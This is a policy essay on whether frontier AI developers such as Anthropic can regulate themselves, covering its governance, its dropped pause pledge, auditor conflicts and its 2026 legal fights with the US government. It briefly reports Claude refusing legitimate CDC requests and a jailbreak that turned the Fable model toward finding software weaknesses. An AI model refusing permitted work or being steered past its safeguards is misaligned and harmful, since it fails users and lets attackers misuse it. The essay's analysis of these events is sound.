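A frontier developer that decides whether its own model is safe enough to release has a conflict of interest, because it earns money if the answer is yes. This can lead it to the wrong answer even if it doesn't lie. When Anthropic (2026) explained a revision of its safety policy in February, it described a "zone of ambiguity" about biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial gave unclear results. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in such cases. Still, when the evidence allows either answer, self-interest can sway people's judgment without their noticing.

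A regulator also needs authority over every company in the field, and a careful developer has authority only over itself. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the resulting problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When several well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone, the one who most underestimates the risk decides for everybody. Suppose five developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10% chance of sincerely misjudging it as safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

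1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Making the developers kinder would not change the 41%, but a single body with the same error rate, whose refusal bound all five, would allow the models to be released 10% of the time. The gap shrinks if the developers tend to make the same mistakes, and a single body that is too cautious would hold back all five at once.

Accountability means that the people at risk can remove or punish whoever decides for them. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic aims to ensure that its models' benefits exceed their harms from the point of view of the world at large. It may weigh strangers' lives generously in doing so, but those strangers did not ask it to and cannot dismiss the company if they disagree with the result.

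A company also lacks a regulator's power to compel information. Anthropic cannot demand a competitor's test results, and it chooses what to publish about its own models. Even when a company is very open, outsiders cannot tell whether its disclosure is complete unless somebody can demand the rest. Voluntary openness can also put a company at a disadvantage. In a passage that Lansing quotes, Anthropic told investors that regulators had used its disclosures to scrutinise it more heavily than less transparent competitors.

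Finally, someone else must be able to correct the regulator's errors. People who make a sincere mistake believe they are right, and a strong sense of mission may make the mistake harder for them to notice. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, warning about "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

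A government agency has most of these properties only if Congress provides them by statute, and it loses its impartiality if it is captured. But a company can't give itself authority over its competitors or make itself answerable to people who have no rights in it.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's managers

Anthropic has tried to build some of these checks into its own structure. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026), its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

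This duty permits directors to sacrifice profit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that its directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that objection.

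The duty gives much less protection to people outside the company. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough, but someone injured by a model could not sue on this ground without such a stake. Experts told ABC News that the company also has wide leeway in how it measures public benefit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

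A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. In October, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that they included Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and that one of the five seats was empty.

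| Who holds power | What they control | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors | The sitting trustees |
| The seven co-founders, through one special share | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors | Nobody; the share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders left in the group |
| Employees | Votes on a few specified matters | Anthropic, by hiring them |
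| Buyers of listed shares | At most 49.9% of the vote on general matters | Anyone with the money can buy |

The trust exercises its power mainly by choosing directors. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) says the filing gives trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal report, calls the trust opaque but says it can stop some company decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees acting together can overrule it. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, notes that the agreement governing the trust is not public. Outsiders therefore have little idea what would happen if the trustees and the founders disagreed about whether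 to release a model.

Anthropic's governance structure is a better defence against greedy investors than most listed companies have. A hedge fund that wanted the company to cut its safety spending could not outvote the founders. But the structure also protects the founders when they are wrong. The trust is a real check, because it could replace directors who backed a reckless decision, though its trustees choose their own successors and no outsider can remove them.

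### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied levels of model capability to required safeguards. Its central commitment was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

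Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. The policy now has one list of measures that Anthropic expects to take whatever its competitors do, and a second list of more ambitious measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It has promised to follow the second list only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments.

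Anthropic gave several reasons. It said that if one developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an Anthropic executive's remark that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that capability levels had turned out to be much harder to identify than it had expected, that the federal government had done little, and that some safeguards might be impossible for any single company. RAND, a research organisation, had described a standard of security against the most capable state hackers and judged it "currently not possible".

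Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic's reasoning may still be right, but by its own account the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before having to keep it. It may have been honest about a promise it expected to break, or it may have removed a restraint just as that restraint was about to require a sacrifice.

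On either reading, Anthropic could release itself from the promise without anyone else's consent. California's SB 53 would not have stopped it, because the law requires a developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but does not require anyone to approve the change. Anthropic's page of past versions lists three further revisions by the end of May.

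Anthropic's own policy similarly concludes that the best way to carry out the industry-wide measures is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers and decide which of their safety arguments are adequate.

### The listing and the Center for AI Safety's statement

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in the largest public offering ever. On November 18, the Center for AI Safety led the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. The signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe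 AI company".

In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), an announcement that Constantin summarises, the Center accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Mowshowitz read the registration document in much the same way. He summarised the core of the business plan as having AI improve AI, and said the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company with that plan has an obvious conflict of interest when it judges how fast self-improvement can safely go.

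Amodei acknowledges part of the problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (late November 2026), where he writes that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices more forcefully, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He also says it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which leaves the company to decide when to stop.

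The second charge, that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, is accurate. The statement's claim that the company "quietly" weakened its pledges is unfair, since Anthropic announced the change and explained it at length. The third charge, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, fits what it did to SB 1047, but in Massachusetts the company supported outside reviews.

The signers include Nate Soares, who runs an institute that warns superintelligent AI could kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some signers run AI companies themselves. People with such different views could not agree on what should replace Anthropic's judgment, so the statement is better evidence of widespread distrust of the company than of which law would help.

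### Fourteen days or sixty

In his November essay, Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait than Anthropic will impose on itself. Before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Amodei called this an experiment and a first small step, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this delay could grow.

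Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waits of 60 and 14 days in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and the 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because a developer keeps doing research with its best existing AI model, which is only slightly weaker than the one it has set aside. These estimates could be well off, but 126 days is only about a third of a year, and in September Amodei hoped that pacing would provide an extra year or two.

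Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants developers to stop altogether, was scathing about the plan. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he allows for six more generations of models before Anthropic loses control and assumes that no progress happens during each wait. The waits then add up to 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thinks a company that might be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was kinder. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he calls the plan a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China.

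The gap between 14 and 60 days is best seen as a measure of how much restraint a company will forgo because it cannot bind its competitors, even when its chief executive thinks the restraint is needed. It is not evidence of bad faith, since a company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors, while a law would make them wait too. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). That delay probably sets it back more than the 14 days do.

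Under the voluntary version, Anthropic also makes the difficult decisions about whether a model advances the frontier, when its training has finished and which research counts as improving capabilities. The outside evaluators it has begun to admit could check those decisions, but only on terms Anthropic agreed to.

### When the inspected choose the inspector

Amodei compares these embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn similar salaries from the industry's funders, they depend on the people they are judging. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the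 arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit.

Anthropic's own policy has a version of this problem, because Anthropic appoints the outside reviewers of its risk reports. It promises to choose experts who have incentives to be candid and no major conflicts of interest. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR, which Amodei names as an example, could rely on donations instead of company money, but the company would still choose which evaluators get access.

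One of the best experiments on this question took place in Gujarat, in western India. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Certain factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor.

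Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups and followed them for two years. The 240 factories in the control group kept the old system. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the other 233, so those factories could not choose their own. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and independent engineers repeated the measurements at some factories. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

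Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

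Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and reported more truthfully when the factory had not hired them, so the new system did not work simply by recruiting more honest people. We cannot tell from the trial how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together.

An AI evaluator has the same incentive to be lenient as a Gujarat auditor whenever a developer picks it and can decline to use it again. The incentive may be stronger in AI, since there are only a few frontier developers and an evaluator that lost one could lose much of its work. Leniency would also be harder to detect. A second engineer can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but researchers have no agreed measure of how much a model would help someone build a weapon. A second evaluator's disagreement therefore wouldn't show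 that the first was wrong, and a lenient evaluator might never have to falsify anything.

The Gujarat regulator could also punish factories, and in serious cases close them, so an honest audit gave a factory a reason to clean up. An evaluator invited in by an AI company can embarrass the company, but it cannot impose a comparable penalty.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some employees of aircraft manufacturers to certify parts of a plane's design on the agency's behalf, which goes further than letting manufacturers choose their inspectors. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees when it developed the 737 MAX, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

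Boeing added software to the aircraft that could push its nose down on the reading of a single sensor. False readings set it off on flights that crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A 2020 investigation by the US House transportation committee found that, years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had described the result as catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who were acting for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the respondents authorised to act for the FAA reported possible undue pressure. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and that deception affected the crew training the agency required from airlines.

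Boeing had strong long-term reasons to avoid a crash, and the grounding of the aircraft cost it around $20 billion. Its interest in safety was real, but with a schedule at stake, bad news from its engineers still did not reach the regulator. The FAA had the legal power to demand the information but did not know what to ask for.

Delegation does not always end this way. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer, and it could not easily have hired enough engineers to replace them. An embedded AI evaluator who works for an outside body would be more independent than Boeing's employees were. A closer parallel is an AI agency with broad legal powers but few specialists, which would have to rely on a developer to tell it which results mattered. The FAA could ground the aircraft once it understood the danger, but most proposals to give a US official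 similar authority over a dangerous model are still bills.

### What a focus on catastrophe leaves out

A company can set the agenda for regulation without bad intent if it is sincere about one danger but pays too little attention to others. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concentrates on what the company calls catastrophic risks, meaning the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. The company says it handles other concerns through its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society. But the policy helped to shape state laws, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act also concentrate on catastrophes. Neither law is mainly about workers replaced by software or job applicants rejected by a biased hiring system.

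Concentrated power is an awkward subject for a company whose founders hold most of the general vote. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of an AI arms race with China makes any limit on corporate power look like an obstacle to national security. Such critics can cite Amodei's November essay, in which he argues against a pause partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

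The charge is only partly fair to Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists economic measures that the company proposed in June, including wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger social safety net. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry would also restrict what insiders, including a company's chief executive, can do with the most powerful models. But Anthropic still chose which measures to propose. A worker or a civil rights group that wanted different ones would have to persuade the company to adopt them, whereas they can lobby a legislature or vote against its members.

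A narrow law can also be the right one. An agency that tests whether models can help people make biological weapons needs different staff from one that investigates hiring discrimination, and other laws already prohibit discrimination. Narrowness does the most damage when a law about catastrophes also stops states from acting on other harms, as parts of the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have done.

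### What only the developers know

The best reply to all this is that regulation needs people who know how the technology works, and frontier developers know most. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012) that the rule against judging one's own case was never absolute. Legislators vote on their own pay, for example, and judges rule on the limits of judicial power. Impartiality has drawbacks, sometimes including a loss of expertise, and he thinks institutions should weigh the two against each other.

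Anthropic can also point to voluntary rules that later became law. When it adopted its policy in 2023, no American statute governed how developers managed catastrophic risk. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such frameworks, and GovAI agrees that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for those rules. Anthropic meanwhile built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and found it could run them at reasonable cost. A legislator who wants to require such filters now has evidence that a company can comply.

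Amodei calls this a race to the top. For example, he asks people who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice. This is his account of his own company, but the spread of safety frameworks fits it.

Amodei has asked for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, so Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Karpf is more persuasive when he argues that Amodei asks the state to require of everyone the tests and audits that Anthropic already performs. A law copied from a company's policy is likely to have the same gaps as the policy. Karpf prefers pressure that the industry did not design. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says that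 the agency could do far more with its existing powers to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

Developers' expertise is a good reason to consult them at length and let them show what is feasible. But it is a weaker reason to let them rule on their own models, because a legislature can require them to share what they know. The 737 MAX shows that such a requirement isn't enough on its own. Officials also need enough specialists of their own to notice when a company has left out a test result.

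## Whether the government can be trusted with the power

If AI companies should not rule on their own models, someone else must, and most of the bills before Congress would give that job to the Commerce Department. None has passed, but the federal government used older laws against Anthropic twice in 2026. In the spring it tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and military contractors, and in June it forced two of the company's models offline. Both episodes are evidence of how officials might use a stronger power.

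Whether to trust a regulator depends on its legitimacy, competence and impartiality. Legitimacy is the right to decide, which an elected government has and a company lacks. Competence is the ability to judge correctly, and impartiality means treating like cases alike. A government can have legitimacy without the other two. An elected president's officials have the right to decide whether a model is too dangerous to sell, but they may not know how to test it, and they may be harder on a critic's model than on a friend's.

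### Two restrictions in a military contract

Judge Rita Lin recounted the history of the military dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks targets by itself.

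In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every departmental contract for AI services include a similar clause, so the demand applied equally to every supplier.

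Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, the department would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or it might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the department would be calling Claude both too dangerous to use and too valuable to lose. On February 26 Amodei refused publicly. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not in good conscience provide the access the department wanted.

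The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. He called the company's people "nut jobs" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if they did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even activity unrelated to defence. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. On March 3 Hegseth signed the formal designation.

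### Two laws and two courts

The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Defense Secretary, for national security systems | The head of any federal agency, for its information technology |
| Whose conduct creates a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
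| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious additions or other subversion of a system | Sabotage, malicious additions, extraction of data or other manipulation of a product |
| Warning to the company | The statute requires none, though the Constitution may | Required in advance, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Where the company can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

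Under either law, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts while a case continues. It suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's directive and the designation under section 3252. The department could still stop buying Claude by ordinary lawful means.

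The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed the harm to Anthropic, which they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. Their refusal depended partly on this comparison and did not settle whether the designation was lawful.

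### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found for Anthropic on free speech, due process and the supply-chain statute.

In constitutional law, retaliation means official punishment for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech, but Lin held that it had not proved this.

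Lin's best evidence of motive came from government documents. The entire written justification for the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the danger had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet the two restrictions had been in Anthropic's terms for two years, and nobody in the department had recorded them as a supply-chain risk. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought an official who feared sabotage would not have written this. At a hearing, she asked a government lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and he declined to answer yes or no.

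On due process, Lin held that Anthropic had a right to be considered for federal work, and that the government took it away without warning the company or letting it answer. A warning might have corrected a serious mistake by Michael, who had written that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In fact, the company can't reach a model once it is running on the department's systems, can't see what users type, and can change the software only by training a new model, which the department tests before using. The government did not dispute any of this in its final arguments, and relied instead on the fear that Anthropic might hide something in a future version.

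Lin also held that the designation broke the statute. Section 3252 covers adversaries who secretly sabotage a system, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on two contract terms. Hegseth's notices to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures, although the law required them to. The department's regulations called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. She also found the designation arbitrary, because officials produced their reasons one business day after Hegseth announced the result and then changed them during the lawsuit. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic.

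Lin did, however, reject Anthropic's argument that the president had violated the separation of powers, and she again left the department free to choose another supplier.

The military had competent people. Its security agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months, and its testers examined each version of Claude before anyone used it. Officials made the decision in a few days, apparently without consulting any of them. A statute that creates an expert office would therefore not guarantee expert decisions unless, at a minimum, it also required officials to consult that office before they act.

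### The appeals court's opposite conclusion

On September 25, two of the three judges in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in a current overseas operation. The two judges held that the department could reasonably worry that Claude might not work when needed.

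Lin's account makes the evidence for both points look weaker. In one case she described, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic quickly helped fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had questioned a software supplier about an operation, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

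The judges also disagreed about motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the reasoning of the majority, which concluded that Amodei's refusal of the clause, and not the company's speech, caused the exclusion. The majority noted that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and that the department had responded by giving it a contract and trying to expand the relationship. Officials kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026, and acted only after he refused the clause.

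Katsas's timeline shows that Anthropic's general advocacy was not enough to provoke the government. Lin's likewise shows that the two restrictions were not enough, since the department had accepted them for two years. The refusal of the new clause and the public quarrel came at almost the same time, so the dates don't show whether one or both provoked the government.

The size of the penalty is better evidence of motive. A customer that loses confidence in a supplier stops buying from it and may forbid its contractors to use the supplier's product in work for that customer, but it does not normally forbid them to use the product for anything else. A military dispute also does not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to give up Claude. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the department's supply chain, so its finding about motive does not cover the president's ban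 or Hegseth's wider one. Retaliation is the better explanation of those two orders. The evidence about the designation itself is more mixed, because officials had a real contractual disagreement as well as a grievance about the press.

The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Because she thought the government had no authority to act, she didn't need to decide whether it had retaliated. Frazier (2026) makes a related criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading even though Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

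On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the judges to agree, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction has been on hold in the Ninth Circuit since April while the Washington case continues. In *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) think Lin's August judgment has probably made that appeal moot, so the government would have to file a new one to challenge the final ruling. Meanwhile, one designation is void and the other remains in force. Lee and colleagues advise contractors to check each contract separately before certifying that they do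 not use Claude.

### The export-control directive of June 2026

The second intervention concerned two new Claude models. Anthropic announced Mythos in April and gave selected partners access for defensive cybersecurity work. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* recounts that the company called the model too dangerous for the public, mainly because of its cyber abilities, and two months later released Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards.

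On June 12 the government placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, the first time it had applied such controls to an AI model. It did so because a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, let people use Fable to find weaknesses in software, which attackers can use to break into computers. Anthropic suspended access for the public and its own staff.

Export controls were a poor legal basis for addressing the danger. They restrict which foreigners may receive a technology, but a jailbreak is just as dangerous in the hands of an American criminal. The controls also apply inside the United States, where giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export to that person's home country. The directive therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including people who might have helped repair the safeguards.

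Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that other leading models had the same weakness. It said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws. If so, officials had treated similar models differently, and the directive did little to reduce the danger because an attacker could switch to a competitor's model. Anthropic had also put unusually strict limits on Fable, which annoyed many customers. The government later withdrew the directive.

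Retaliation is a possible motive, since Anthropic was suing the government at the time and was the only developer the directive named. But Lin's finding concerns actions that different officials took in February and March for different stated reasons, so it does not establish why the government acted in June.

Officials may have misunderstood how common jailbreaks are. They may also have looked at Anthropic first because it had advertised what Mythos could do. Other parts of the government were cooperating with the company on the same model. Amodei had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks at the White House in April, and Lin noted news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos. This makes a coordinated campaign against Anthropic less likely, although one office can pursue a grievance while another works with the company.

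The withdrawal is consistent with either motive. Honest officials might withdraw the order after learning that other models shared the flaw, but vindictive officials might also withdraw it once they had made their point. Proving retaliation would take more evidence, such as messages between the officials, or signs that they knew a competitor's model had the same flaw and ignored it. Even if the motive was innocent, the episode is evidence against the government's competence, because officials took two models away from everyone over a flaw that at least one competitor's model apparently shared.

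### The government's defence

The government's defenders begin with legitimacy, arguing that the people who set the terms of war should answer to voters. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In the institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but says it can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

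A detail from the negotiations supports him. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two lines. Anthropic was offering to make exceptions, and there is no evidence that it ever tried to stop an operation. Still, a commander might reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier's answer during an attack. Unlike the president who ordered the attack, the executive giving that answer would not be accountable to voters.

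This is a good reason for the military to buy from someone else, and Anthropic had offered to help it change suppliers. The argument does not justify punishing a company for declining to sell on the military's terms. A supplier has a veto only if its customer cannot buy elsewhere, and Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors.

The government also argued that ordinary contract remedies are not enough because AI models are too hard to inspect. A Justice Department lawyer told Lin in July that such models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the military could not assess them as it would a piece of hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can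 Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the September opinion's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

Models do behave unpredictably, and a refusal at the wrong moment could cost lives. But the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other such model, so opacity can't explain why it excluded only Anthropic. The argument is also a problem for anyone who wants federal regulation, because an agency that decides which models are too dangerous to release would have to do what the Justice Department called so difficult. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, may do it better than the Pentagon, but the government's own lawyers have given Congress a reason to ask whether it can.

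Secrecy is another reason to give officials the benefit of the doubt. They may know from intelligence sources that a foreign government is misusing a model, and publishing the evidence could expose the source. Courts therefore give weight to the executive's judgment on national security instead of deciding the matter afresh. Judges can also read secret evidence in private, and the government can still show a company whatever is not secret. Neither step was needed in the case before Lin, where the government put its entire record on the public docket and offered no evidence that secrecy had prevented it from warning Anthropic. Secret information might explain the June directive, for which the public evidence is much thinner.

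The last argument is that a company which calls its product dangerous should expect the government to believe it. Anthropic said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public, then sold a restricted version two months later. When somebody bypassed the restrictions, officials had already heard from Anthropic that the underlying model was dangerous. Amodei has also said that the government should be able to block dangerous models, so he can hardly object to intervention in principle. An administration that ignored his warnings would have failed in its duty.

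His warnings justify a quick response, but not every kind of response. Officials could have asked Anthropic to repair the safeguard by a deadline, or run the same attack on competing models. If a public warning makes a company more likely than its silent competitors to lose its product, companies will learn to say less about the dangers they find, and regulators who depend on them for information will know less. Officials therefore have a practical reason to be impartial, in addition to fairness.

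### One administration and government in general

Lin's ruling on the directives partly establishes that this administration punished a company for criticising it, and a power to block models would plausibly let it do so more severely. To conclude that the government should not have that power, opponents of federal regulation also need to show that its abuse would do more harm than leaving the decision to the developers. The administration's conduct is evidence only about the first of these harms.

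The same reasoning would justify abolishing most of the state, since governments have also abused the police and the tax system. Legislators have more often limited such powers than removed them. After President Nixon's White House tried to use tax audits against his political enemies, Congress kept the tax service but restricted who could see people's tax returns. In 1998 it also made it a crime for a president to request an audit of a particular taxpayer.

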